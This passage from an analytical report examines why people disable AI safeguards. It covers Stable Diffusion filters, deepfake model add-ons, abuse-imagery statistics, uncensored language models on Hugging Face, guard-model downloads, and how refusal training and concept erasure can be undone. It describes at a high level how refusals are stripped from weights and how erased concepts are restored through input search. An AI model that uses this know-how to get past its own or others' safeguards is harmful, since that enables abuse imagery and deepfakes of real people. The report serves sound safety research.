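Runtime cost appears once among the six, as a shortage of memory, while false blocks appear three times. Nobody complains about delay, and Boykis called the check "amazingly fast" even though the filter had blacked out her pictures of dolphins.

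Six sources are too few to estimate how common each motive was. Most come from programmers and companies, and someone who wanted nude pictures had little reason to say so on a course forum. The table therefore probably understates demand for adult content. It is less likely to understate complaints about speed, because they aren't embarrassing to make.

### Programs that came without a filter

Many home users never had to remove the filter, because it is separate from the generator's weights and runs only if the developer of the surrounding program includes it. Boykis wrote in 2022 that the model people downloaded to run on their own hardware had no filter, unlike the version in Diffusers. That is true of the weights alone, but a home user's program could still add a filter, as InvokeAI does. ComfyUI seems to have come without one, since a separate add-on exists for it.

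Stable Diffusion 2 also seems to have come without the safety filter. On 24 November 2022, patrickvonplaten (2022), in *Make sure warning is not displayed for safety checker*, changed the model's files on Hugging Face to silence a warning about the filter. Diffusers was most likely warning users that the filter was missing.

At least one user wanted the safety filter back and asked how to turn it on in the thread *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?* Others explained how to attach the old filter, and one of them did not think it was tied to any particular version of Stable Diffusion. These users had to do extra work to add a safeguard, whereas the usual argument about open models assumes that the work is in removing one.

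Nobody knows what share of home users disable the filter. There is no central record of which safeguards run on private machines, and a download of the filter's files does not show that anyone uses them. A survey asking people whether they had turned a filter off would miss those whose program never included one.

### The Stable Diffusion 2 episode

The release of Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022 was an imperfect natural experiment on why users object to safeguards. Stability AI had removed adult images from the training data, a safeguard that adds no delay or memory use when someone runs the model, and the old filter was apparently gone. If users had objected to safeguards mainly because of runtime overhead, they should have welcomed the change.

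The technology news site The Decoder reported that parts of the community accused Stability AI of censorship and of restricting artistic freedom. A group called Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money on Kickstarter for models without restrictions. One of its moderators compared image generators to an artist's brush, which does not restrict what people paint.

Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, replied that the purpose was to protect children, not to censor nudity as such. An image generator can combine concepts it has learned separately, so one trained on images of both children and sexual activity may be able to produce abuse imagery. Mostaque concluded that an open model had to leave out one or the other. He also told critics they could train the model further on adult pictures, since adding material to a finished model is much easier than removing it.

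Users also complained that artists' names no longer worked as before. Many people had used the name of the game artist Greg Rutkowski in prompts, but adding "in the style of Greg Rutkowski" did not give the expected look. Rutkowski had publicly criticised the copying of artists' styles, so some users suspected that Stability AI had deliberately removed artists' work.

Mostaque denied this and blamed a new text encoder, the part of the model that turns a prompt into numbers. Version 2.0 had replaced OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP, a similar model trained on data from the non-profit group LAION. According to Mostaque, OpenAI's training data included many celebrities and artists, while LAION's did not.

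Stability AI thus changed two things at once:

| | OpenAI's text encoder | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| **Adult images in the training data** | Stable Diffusion 1.x | Not released in 2022 |
| **Adult images removed** | Not released in 2022 | Stable Diffusion 2.0 |

A proper experiment would need all four combinations of encoder (old or new) and training data (filtered or unfiltered). Users' complaints about the old encoder with filtered data, for example, would have shown how much they minded the filtering alone.

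Still, the two complaints can be separated fairly well. Removing adult images made the model worse at nudity, as intended. The encoder better explains the loss of a fantasy artist's style than the removal of adult images does, because an encoder that has rarely seen a name gives the generator little information about what that name should look like. Mostaque had an interest in denying that his company had targeted artists, but his account fits how the model works. The general disappointment with version 2.0 is harder to attribute to one change or the other, because someone who missed both nudity and celebrities had two reasons to stay with the old version.

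Many people stayed with Stable Diffusion 1.5. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that it still had over 3 million monthly downloads on Hugging Face around January 2025, more than two years after version 2.0 came out. The two most popular versions were 1.5 and SDXL, a later model, with about 5 million monthly downloads between them. SDXL's popularity shows that users were willing to move to a newer model, so habit alone does not explain why they passed over version 2.

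These downloads do not show how many people stayed because of the filtering. An older model can remain popular because people have built add-ons and tutorials around it, and automated systems may account for some of the downloads.

*Video Deepfake Abuse* reported that users made relatively few adult versions of the 2.x models. This does not show that people made fewer adult pictures overall, because anyone who wanted them could keep using 1.5, which Stability AI could not recall.

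### Models altered to depict real people

Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute studied models that users had altered to produce deepfakes, which the researchers define as synthetic images of identifiable people that look authentic. They examined the descriptions, labels and download counts of models on Hugging Face and Civitai, a site for sharing image models. For ethical reasons, they did not generate any images.

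By the end of 2024, Civitai had 34,439 models with the label "Celebrity". They had been downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022, an average of about 430 each. Most were small add-ons that adapt an existing generator to one person's appearance. Not all of the subjects were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

A small group made many of the add-ons. The 34,439 models came from 2,804 accounts. One account had uploaded 975 of them, while almost half had uploaded only one. This fits the earlier point that one person's work can spare thousands of others the effort. *Video Deepfake Abuse* describes a similar supply chain for video, with tens of developers, thousands of people who modify models and millions of users.

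Hawkins and colleagues then labelled 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux by hand. Flux is a family of open-weight image generators that Black Forest Labs released in August 2024.

| Model family | Versions examined | Made to depict real people | Advertised as sexual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 10,991 | 7.3% | 3.7% |
| Flux | 4,358 | 29% | 4.8% |

Uploads of celebrity models to Civitai rose sharply in the month Flux was released. By December 2024, 44% of the new Flux add-ons in the sample depicted identifiable people. Hawkins and colleagues attribute much of the growth to techniques that let people adapt a model cheaply at home. About 96% of the models made to depict real people targeted women.

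The sexual versions had more downloads on average than the other versions. On Hugging Face, they made up 4.6% of the Stable Diffusion versions in the sample but 9.3% of monthly downloads. For Flux, they made up 3.4% of versions and 12.6% of downloads. Some users of open models want sexual pictures, although most downloads in the sample were of other versions.

The number of sexual deepfake models is harder to establish. Civitai's rules banned sexual images of real people, so creators had a reason to hide what a model was for. Only 0.2% of the celebrity models had the label "nude", but 14.5% had the label "sexy". Hawkins and colleagues found other signs of sexual intent in some descriptions, but these signs do not prove that anyone used a model to make a sexual picture. The figures also leave out privately shared models.

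The study does not measure how many people disabled a filter. It includes someone who downloads a celebrity add-on to make a picture of an actor in a spacesuit, even if they leave the filter on, but leaves out someone who makes nude pictures of imaginary people with the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 in a program without a filter.

People make these add-ons to get pictures that the original model could not produce, not to save computation. Training an add-on takes extra computing time, and the finished add-on does not make the generator faster.

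More recently, *Video Deepfake Abuse* found that adult AI video comes disproportionately from a small number of models, including the open-weight Wan 2.x family. Altered versions of Wan spread largely through a few sites, including Civitai. Newer models thus play much the same role in video that Stable Diffusion and Flux played in still images.

### Child abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation, finds child sexual abuse imagery online and works to have it removed. In October 2026 it announced that it had found more AI-generated images of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025 (*IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found*, 2026). *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reported 6,310 images for the half-year, compared with 4,512 for 2025. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which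 analysts recorded age and sex.

The reported 40% increase compares six months of 2026 with all of 2025. The monthly average rose from 376 still images to 1,052, which is 2.8 times as high. But 2025 was a low year for still images. The IWF counted 15,036 AI-generated images and videos over 2024 and 2025 together, according to its page *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. Subtracting the 8,029 from 2025 leaves about 7,000 for 2024, of which only 13 were videos. The monthly average for still images in early 2026 was therefore about 1.8 times the 2024 average.

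AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse increased from 13 to 3,443 in 2025, while still images fell. Images and videos together rose by 14%, the IWF reported in *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Its analysts believe that some offenders switched from pictures to video when new open video models became available, but the IWF does not record this systematically.

The counts also depend on where analysts look and what the public reports. A single report can contain many files, so a few large collections could change the yearly total considerably. The 8,029 images and videos in 2025 came from 491 reports, an average of about 16 each. The number of reports also rose, from 193 in 2024, so larger collections alone don't explain the increase in 2025.

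The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes open-source systems as "the tool of choice" for offenders who generate child sexual abuse material. According to the report, these systems run on a private computer, accept any prompt, have no effective moderation, and can be trained further on abuse images. On some dark web forums, offenders advise each other against hosted models because a provider might keep records that identify them.

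This evidence comes from what analysts see on forums, and the IWF does not publish the share of images that came from each type of model. Some files record which model made them, but creators can delete that information. Analysts have also found criminal images on chatbot services, so not all of the material comes from models running on private machines. Casper and colleagues also describe altered open-weight models as the most common tools for making this imagery, but they cite earlier IWF work, so they do not independently confirm the finding.

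The IWF's account suggests that offenders prefer open models mainly for secrecy and control. Its analysts also describe offenders who use powerful hardware and spend months mastering complicated methods. A filter that adds a second to each picture would hardly matter to these offenders, and making it faster would not persuade them to leave it on.

The harm extends to children who have never met the person making the images. British children have filed more reports of faked or manipulated explicit images of themselves in 2026 than in all of 2025, according to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). Those reports do not identify the tools used to make the images.

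### Changing rules at model-sharing sites

Model-sharing sites cannot see what people do with models on their own computers, but they control which altered models are easy to find. By the end of 2024, Hugging Face had banned content published without the consent of the people it depicted. Hawkins and colleagues still found almost 200 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux there for depicting real people, and none of the descriptions they examined mentioned consent.

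Civitai's narrower rules banned sexual pictures of real people but did not clearly ban models that could make them, so a creator could upload such a model with innocent sample pictures. Civitai was stricter about children. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse imagery, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models there designed to make photorealistic pictures of minors. The difference suggests that a site can keep some kinds of model off its public pages if it tries.

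Other companies put pressure on Civitai. In December 2023 its cloud computing provider, OctoML, ended their relationship after reports that users were generating possible child abuse imagery (Engadget, *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider*). Payment processors had a larger effect in 2025. Under pressure from them, Civitai banned several kinds of extreme content and made models of real people harder to find and earn money from (404 Media, *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*).

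That was not enough to keep its payment service. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that Civitai would stop taking card payments on 23 May 2025. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported that the site then banned all models designed to reproduce a real person's likeness, citing payment companies and new laws. Tensor.Art, a similar site, also restricted pornographic and celebrity models under pressure from payment companies. It described the restrictions as temporary, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

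In response to the ban, users uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is about 15% of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai, so most did not reappear in that collection, although people may have shared others privately or on other sites. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that a Hugging Face spokeswoman, responding to questions, said its team was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines and asked people to report any they knew of.

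In the earlier formula for the effort of removing a safeguard, R = A / N + d, these bans mainly raise d, the effort of finding and downloading an altered model. They can discourage casual users but do not affect anyone who already has a copy.

Hugging Face also hosts Spaces, web pages where visitors can use a model without downloading it. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics, examined Spaces for editing images. Seven of the nine most popular tools complied with a plain request to undress a woman, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026). Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests. The researchers used an AI-generated picture in their test to limit harm.

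AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) found that only 3% of the Spaces in its audit showed any sign of checking their output. Of the monitored requests, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those (about 61% of all monitored requests) sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. The researchers relied partly on a language model's judgements and left out private Spaces. The 61% also cannot represent people who edit images in general, because people whose requests are refused elsewhere have a particular reason to use a Space without a filter.

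Two days after the report appeared, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) wrote to Hugging Face to ask what review a Space had to pass before the public could use it. Visitors to a Space cannot remove a filter from it, because they cannot change the copy running on the server. The people who set up these Spaces had either left filters out or removed them before opening the tools to the public.

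## Evidence from language model communities

The Stable Diffusion filter is separate from the generator, and someone who switches it off at home leaves no public trace. A language model's refusal behavior is trained into its weights, so removing it creates a new model. Many people upload these models to Hugging Face, where researchers can count them.

### How many uncensored models there are

The most recent count is in 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, which covers January 2024 to early March 2026. 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some in Chinese or Japanese, and checked everything 15 prolific accounts had published. This produced 17,727 candidate repositories, the pages that hold a model's files. The language model GPT-5 sorted the repositories into categories and rejected 30% as irrelevant.

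| Category | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies | 8,164 |
| Blends of several models | 547 |
| Datasets for removing safeguards | 178 |
| Total | 12,360 |

An original is a model whose uploader deliberately weakened its safety behaviour. The uploader of a compressed copy only repackaged a model that was already uncensored.

GPT-5 made its decisions in a single pass. Nobody checked them against human judgements, and 10a Labs did not measure the error rate. The count also leaves out private copies and other model-sharing sites.

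Two earlier studies arrived at different totals. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* is the source of the download figures given earlier. *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, by Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), looked at how models are related. A model's description may not say that it is uncensored, but it often names the model it was built from and the data it was trained on. Lin and colleagues linked 17,104 models and 1,309 datasets into a network and trained a program to classify each model partly by its neighbours. For example, a model trained on a dataset of toxic conversations is probably uncensored, whatever its description says.

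| Study | Data up to | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Models without adequate safeguards, including copies | 11,598 |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | September 2025 | Models whose names, labels or descriptions contain certain keywords, including copies | 8,608 |
| *Uncensored Open-weight Models* | March 2026 | Models altered to remove refusals, not including copies | 3,471 |

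Most of the gap between 3,471 and 11,598 comes from the copies. Without its 8,647 compressed models, Lin and colleagues' total falls to 2,951.

The definitions differ too. Lin and colleagues included models that never had safeguards, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, so that model's nearly 20 million downloads are not evidence that people remove safeguards. 10a Labs counted only deliberate changes, but its data run several months longer and include a period of rapid growth.

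Sokhansanj's keyword search is the simplest method and probably the least accurate. In a test by Lin and colleagues on models whose status they already knew, a keyword search classified 74% correctly, compared with 99% for their own method. But the test models had unusually clear descriptions, so both methods may do worse on other models.

### How much the alterations change

A model labeled "uncensored" may still refuse some requests. Sokhansanj tested 20 altered models and 5 unaltered ones on 50 unsafe prompts. In the first version of *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, the altered models complied with 74.1% of the prompts on average and the unaltered ones with 18.8%. The journal version reports 80.0% and 19.2%.

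A language model judged whether each answer complied. For the journal version, Sokhansanj compared five candidate judges with human judgements of 300 answers. The worst agreed with the human about compliance in 68% of cases, while GPT-5, which Sokhansanj chose, agreed in 99.7%.

Some of the "unsafe" prompts call for content that would be legal in many countries. One is a request for a poem praising Taiwan's sovereignty, which Sokhansanj included to cover Chinese rules as well as European ones. The overall compliance rates are therefore a poor measure of how often models give dangerous help. Compliance with requests for harmful instructions, such as a phishing script, rose from practically zero to more than 75%.

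Lin and colleagues found a similar result with different prompts. Uncensored models answered without a recognisable refusal 69% of the time, compared with 23% for models with safeguards. GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of the answers on a scale from 1 to 5, with an average of 4.2 for uncensored models and 1.9 for models with safeguards.

Larger models were not consistently more compliant. A model with about 14 billion parameters ranked sixth for compliance among those Sokhansanj tested, ahead of several much larger ones. Someone with an ordinary graphics card can therefore run a model that refuses as little as one that needs a data centre, although the larger model may give better answers.

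### Faster production

According to 10a Labs, people published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before November 2025, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. An automated tool released around November 2025 lowered the skill needed to make them. The number of accounts producing such models grew from about 640 to more than 1,055.

The tool probably doesn't explain the whole increase. It accounted for 54% of the originals in early 2026. If the rate was still about 338 a month, people made roughly 155 a month by other means, still well above the earlier average of 89. But that average covers nearly two years, and the rate just before the tool appeared may have been higher.

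The growth continued after 10a Labs stopped collecting data. NPR reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one common method, up from about 600 in 2024.

In the earlier formula for the effort of removal, R = A / N + d, the tool lowers A, the effort of altering a model. That matters most to the people who make uncensored models. For everyone else, A was already divided among thousands of users, so the main effort is d, finding a version that runs on their computer.

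### Copies for home computers

Redistribution reduces that effort. 10a Labs found 2.4 compressed copies for every original, but the copies were spread unevenly. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one account's 192 originals, or more than nine per original. The other originals averaged about two.

Three accounts made 52% of all the compressed copies. The largest made 2,905 and takes public requests for models to compress. Another made 364 but has converted more than 26,000 models in total, so it seems to compress almost anything, censored or not. Only 24% of the accounts that alter models also publish compressed copies. A person who objects to refusals can therefore upload one large file and rely on others, who may have no opinion about refusals, to make it small enough to run at home.

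Compression hardly affects how often a model refuses. In Lin and colleagues' tests, compressed models answered 68% of harmful prompts, and their uncompressed versions answered 72%. A third of the uncensored models Lin and colleagues found on Hugging Face had also spread to other platforms.

People compress models mostly to save memory, and those who alter models also favour small ones. 10a Labs found that 41% of the repositories were for models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which suit home graphics cards and laptops. The most common size in Sokhansanj's data was 8.1 billion parameters.

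Sokhansanj's download figures seem to contradict this. Compressed models made up 47.5% of the repositories but only 10.1% of downloads, and Sokhansanj concludes that users prefer models at full or nearly full precision. The 10.1% is hard to believe because it would be about 4.3 million downloads, and the largest of the three copying accounts alone had 9.2 million in the same dataset. Sokhansanj classified a model as full precision if its description did not state how far it had been compressed, which probably put many compressed models in the wrong group.

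Hugging Face also counts downloads differently for different kinds of file. According to its *Models Download Stats*, the site normally counts requests for a small configuration file, including requests that only check the file without fetching it. For GGUF, the usual compressed format on home computers, it counts every model file, so downloading a repository with ten compressed versions adds ten to the total. Comparing downloads across formats is therefore unreliable, and the number of compressed copies people make is better evidence that memory limits what they run.

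Memory limits apply equally to models with safeguards, which is why developers release many ordinary models with about 8 billion parameters. Small models also take less compute to alter. The popularity of small uncensored models shows that their users have limited hardware, not that users removed refusals to save memory.

### Demand for answers, not speed

Removing refusals from the weights doesn't save memory or computation. It may increase computation, because the model has to compute every token, and a refusal is often a sentence or two while an answer can run to several pages. The people who made the 3,471 original uncensored models must therefore have wanted something other than speed.

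Their descriptions indicate what. Lin and colleagues searched the models' labels and descriptions for words that indicate a purpose.

| Purpose | Share of 11,598 models |
|---|---|
| General uncensored content | 44% |
| Explicit roleplay | 30% |
| Sexual content | 21% |
| Explicit storytelling | 20% |
| Offensive cybersecurity | 4% |
| Medical advice and anatomy | 3% |

A model can appear in several rows. Sexual material is a common purpose, and hacking is much rarer. The shares are rough because compressed copies usually repeat the original's description, so a model copied 20 times can count 21 times.

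Lin and colleagues looked only for types of content, so speed could not have appeared as a motive in this table. Neither study shows how the same people would treat a guard model, which does use memory and computation. They might leave one out to save memory, to get answers it would block, or both.

### What people build with the models

10a Labs found the 1,643 applications on GitHub. About 30 new ones appeared each month in mid-2024, compared with 140 to 188 a month in late 2025.

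The growth sped up in mid-2025, several months before the surge in new models, so the surge cannot have started it. 10a Labs attributes the growth to easier installation, especially through Ollama, a program that downloads and runs a language model with one command. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention Ollama, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. Dolphin, a family of uncensored models in Ollama's main library, powers 30% of the applications.

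This explanation is plausible, but it relies on timing. Other changes in 2025, such as better AI tools for writing code, could also have increased the number of applications. 10a Labs did not compare this growth with the growth in applications built on ordinary models, which would have helped separate the causes.

Download counts give some further support. In December 2025, Dolphin 3 had 3.5 million downloads in Ollama's main library, while *dolphin3-abliterated*, a further altered version uploaded by a user, had 42,500. Fewer people may have downloaded the altered version because it was harder to find, or because Dolphin 3 already refused few enough requests to satisfy them.

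10a Labs classified every application as either explicitly malicious (25%) or ambiguous, so a program for writing crime novels could at best count as ambiguous.

Lin and colleagues found a much smaller share of malicious applications. Two security professionals read the GitHub projects that mentioned an uncensored model by name and identified 229 applications. They classed 14 (6%) as malicious, all of which were for explicit roleplay or storytelling, and described most of the rest as having benign purposes. 10a Labs had also searched for types of application, which may have brought in more hacking tools, and it used GPT-5 instead of human readers for at least part of the work. The share of applications found to be malicious evidently depends on how researchers search and what they call malicious.

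Few of these applications seem to have many users. The 1,643 projects have about 11,600 stars in total, an average of seven each, where a star is a bookmark from another GitHub user. The number of applications is therefore better evidence of what programmers wanted to try than of what the public uses.

### What makers say about their reasons

Eric Hartford, whose case for uncensored models came up earlier, makes Dolphin. A description of Dolphin 3.0 reposted on Ollama frames the model's appeal in terms of control: "Dolphin does not impose its ethics or guidelines on you." It adds that users are responsible for what they generate. The model's Hugging Face page, *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B*, invites users to write rules for how the model should behave.

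In the description of an earlier version, which another user also reposted on Ollama, Hartford says he removed "alignment and bias" from the training data to make the model more compliant. He advises users to add their own "alignment layer" before offering the model as a service. His position is therefore compatible with runtime safeguards that the person running the model chooses. His advice also fits the difference between a private user and a school or business, which has other people to protect.

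Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the automated removal tool, compared AI to a search engine in his interview with NPR. He described criminal use as "a corollary of what AI models are: namely, tools".

Neither maker presents removing refusals as a way to make a model faster. Public statements like these are likely to leave out motives such as fraud, but a maker would have no reason to hide a gain in speed, which would be a selling point.

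### Selling uncensored models

Some companies charge for access to uncensored models. According to 10a Labs, Venice.ai offers 144 models, including mainstream ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Venice.ai commissioned Hartford to make an uncensored version of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, and says it refuses 2.2% of requests. Volunteers published 73 compressed copies of this version, some through the same accounts that copy hobbyists' models.

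Venice.ai charges $0.20 per million input tokens for its general uncensored model and $0.50 for one designed for roleplay. Together AI also lists Llama Guard 4 at $0.20 per million tokens, so using it to check every prompt at that rate would double the input cost of the general model. Venice.ai would have little reason to add a guard even if it were free, because its customers are paying for a model that does not refuse.

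Customers pay for hosted access even though they could download similar models for free. *Venice Role Play Uncensored GGUF* on Hugging Face, for example, is a compressed roleplay model for home use. Hardware is probably part of the reason. A 24-billion-parameter model needs about 48 gigabytes at 16 bits or 12 gigabytes at 4 bits, and a Dolphin model of that size takes up 13 gigabytes on Ollama. Someone with an 8-gigabyte graphics card can't run it at a good speed. The memory needed for the model itself therefore leads some people who want no safeguards to use a hosted service.

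Venice.ai is one of several such businesses. Lin and colleagues identified 52 websites that ran uncensored open models, 37 of which offered explicit roleplay. The sites required payment for about 59% of the uncensored models they offered. One site, Muah.AI, sold memberships for $19.99 to $99.99 a month and had more than 14,000 active users on its discussion server. Lin and colleagues found 183 accounts there that reported paying. This is a minimum count of paying customers, because most would have no reason to announce it.

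Lin and colleagues found that 25 of the 52 sites used a model commercially in a way its licence did not allow.

### Do home users install guard models?

People who run a language model at home can add a guard model, and Ollama offers several. The table compares Ollama's download counts for three guard models and two assistants.

| Model | Type | Downloads | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin 3 | Uncensored assistant | 3.5 million | December 2025 |
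| Mistral Small | Ordinary assistant | 3 million | May 2026 |
| ShieldGemma | Guard | 864,400 | May 2026 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Guard | 132,000 | April 2026 |
| Granite Guardian 3 | Guard | 61,600 | November 2025 |

The download figures come from Ollama's general library and its pages for the Dolphin family, ShieldGemma, gpt-oss-safeguard and IBM's Granite models. The guard models have fewer downloads than the assistants, but ShieldGemma's total is still substantial.

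Businesses and researchers may account for much of the use of guard models. Ollama's *llama guard3* describes checking a model's responses before customers see them. Ollama's *OpenAI gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) suggests using that model to filter requests and answers and to label online content for safety teams. These are not typical home uses. LM Studio, a desktop program for running models, may be closer to the home market. In August 2026, LM Studio's *gpt oss safeguard 20b* showed only 8,200 downloads of the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard. LM Studio's total number of users is unknown, so this figure can't be turned into a share.

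The counts can also change abruptly. An old Dolphin model based on Mistral had 460,600 downloads on Ollama in December 2025 and 1.3 million in June 2026, although its latest version dates from March 2024. It gained more downloads in those six months than in its first two years. Automated downloads seem a more likely cause than a sudden rush of new users. ShieldGemma's count also varies widely, with another copy of its Ollama page showing 352,300.

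A model's download count on one site is a rough upper limit on how many people got it there, because each of them had to download it at least once. So at most 864,400 people had downloaded ShieldGemma through Ollama by May 2026. The real number could be far smaller, and the limit does not cover people who got the model elsewhere.

Even a home user who downloads a guard model may not be using it as a safeguard. ShieldGemma answers yes or no when asked whether a text breaks its rules. To protect a conversation, the user also needs a program that sends every message to ShieldGemma and acts on the answer. Download counts don't distinguish someone who tried the model once out of curiosity from someone who runs it every day.

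The protection may also be weak. ShieldGemma's smallest version uses 1.7 gigabytes, which leaves room for an assistant on many graphics cards, but it caught only 18% of harmful prompts in the BELLS-O test. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard is designed for a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, so it can fill many home cards by itself.

Ollama or LM Studio could get a better estimate by recording, with users' permission, when a guard and an assistant run together and how much memory each computer has. If guards were common on computers with a lot of memory and rare on those with little, memory would be a likely reason for leaving them out. If guards were rare on both, it would probably mean that most home users don't want one or don't know that one exists.

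## Safeguards built into the weights

Few home users seem to run a guard model, but everyone who runs a downloaded model gets the safeguards in its weights, which add no delay or memory use and cannot be deleted as a separate file. The developer pays for these safeguards once. If building them costs C and people use the model n times, the cost per use is C / n, which falls as use grows. A runtime safeguard adds the same overhead to every use. But safeguard training can also make the model worse at legitimate tasks, and that loss affects every use.

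### Refusal training

Refusal training starts with a language model that can already answer questions. The developer collects harmful requests, along with harmless ones that resemble them, and pairs each request with the answer the model should give. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

loss = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the request, yₜ is the t-th token of the desired answer, and P is the probability the model gives that token after reading everything before it. The first token of a refusal adds 4.6 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 1%, but only 0.1 if the probability is 90%. Developers often continue with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a grader scores them.

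The harmless examples matter because a model trained only on refusals will refuse too much. Quality therefore suffers in the same way as with a guard model, because some harmless requests get no answer.

Refusal training mostly changes when a model answers and leaves what it knows in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a finding by Jain and colleagues (2023) that such training usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities the model keeps. This makes the safeguard easy to undo. Casper and colleagues report that further training has reversed the best methods of this kind within dozens of weight updates. The same is true of unlearning methods, which try to suppress knowledge in a finished model. People have used this weakness to make the thousands of uncensored models on Hugging Face.

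### Concept erasure

Concept erasure aims to change what an image model can draw. The method in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, called Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), starts from a statement about probabilities:

P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(c | x)^η

Here x is a picture, c is the unwanted concept, and P_old(c | x) is the original model's probability that x shows c. The division makes a picture less likely the more clearly it shows c, and η sets the strength of this effect. With η at 1, the likelihood of a picture with a 90% probability of showing the concept, relative to one with a 1% probability, is 90 times lower than in the original model.

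A diffusion model predicts noise, so the formula needs translating. Bayes' rule replaces P_old(c | x) with P_old(x | c) / P_old(x), apart from a constant. Taking logarithms gives

log P_new(x) = log P_old(x) − η [log P_old(x | c) − log P_old(x)] + constant

A noise prediction corresponds to the slope of a log probability, apart from a scaling factor, so each term becomes a prediction the network can make. Using z for the noisy picture, as before, the target for training is

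target = ε_old(z) − η [ε_old(z, c) − ε_old(z)]

and training reduces the squared error, the form in which Ziv and Sharif (2026), in *Haste Makes Waste?*, restate it:

loss = ‖ε_new(z, c) − target‖²

The terms do the following:

- ε_old(z) is the original model's prediction without a prompt. It keeps the target close to an ordinary picture.
- ε_old(z, c) − ε_old(z) is the direction in which naming the concept moves the picture. The minus sign in front reverses it.
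- η sets how far the target moves in the reversed direction.
- ε_new(z, c) is the edited model's prediction when a prompt names the concept. It is the only term that training changes.

Suppose that, for one value in the picture, the original model predicts 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 with the concept named. With η at 1, the target is 0.2 minus the difference of 0.3, or −0.1. In each round, the edited model produces a partly denoised picture of the concept, the frozen original makes its two predictions, and the program adjusts the edited model slightly to bring its prediction closer to the target.

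The developer also has to choose which weights to train. Cross-attention layers use the prompt to guide the image. Training only these layers (ESD-x) removes an artist's style when a prompt names the artist and has little effect on other styles. Training the remaining layers (ESD-u) works better for nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it. However, erasing Van Gogh's style with ESD-u also made other artists' styles less distinctive.

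Erasure takes 1,000 updates on one picture at a time. If each update takes about half the work of a normal 50-step generation, the total is roughly the work of making 500 pictures, or about half an hour on the RTX 4090 in the earlier timing test. Safe Latent Diffusion would add that much delay over about 1,400 images. Training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered data took 150,000 GPU-hours, but Stability AI would have needed most of that time to train a new model even without filtering. Erasure therefore saves computation mainly when a developer discovers a problem in a finished model.

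### Whether erasure removes a concept

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* states in its abstract that the method "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights", but the body of the paper says only that users cannot easily circumvent it.

Lu and colleagues tested the stronger claim in 2025. They distinguished destroying a model's knowledge of a concept from teaching the model to avoid the concept when a prompt names it. Avoidance looks like successful erasure under ordinary prompts, but the right input may bring the concept back. They erased ten kinds of object and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then searched automatically for inputs that would restore them. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept, and how often it recognised unrelated concepts the model should still be able to draw.

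| Method | Erased concept, ordinary prompt | Erased concept, after search | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 52.2% |

The search restored the concept in about a third of ESD-u's pictures and two thirds of ESD-x's without changing any weights. Changing the sampling process, without searching for a special input, restored it in 28% of ESD-u's pictures and 31% of ESD-x's. Anyone who holds the weights controls both the inputs and the sampling, so the claim in the abstract is wrong. The weaker claim still holds for ordinary prompts, which restored the concept at most 4% of the time.

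The methods that withstood the search did more damage to the model's pictures of other concepts. After gradient ascent, which trains the model directly to make the target concept unlikely, the classifier recognised only about half of the pictures of unrelated concepts.

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, argue that no better algorithm can fully escape this trade-off. Related concepts, such as horses and donkeys, produce overlapping patterns of activations inside the network. Suppressing one pattern disturbs the other. Under two assumptions about how activations affect the finished picture, they prove that

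γ ≥ κ (1 − ε) / L

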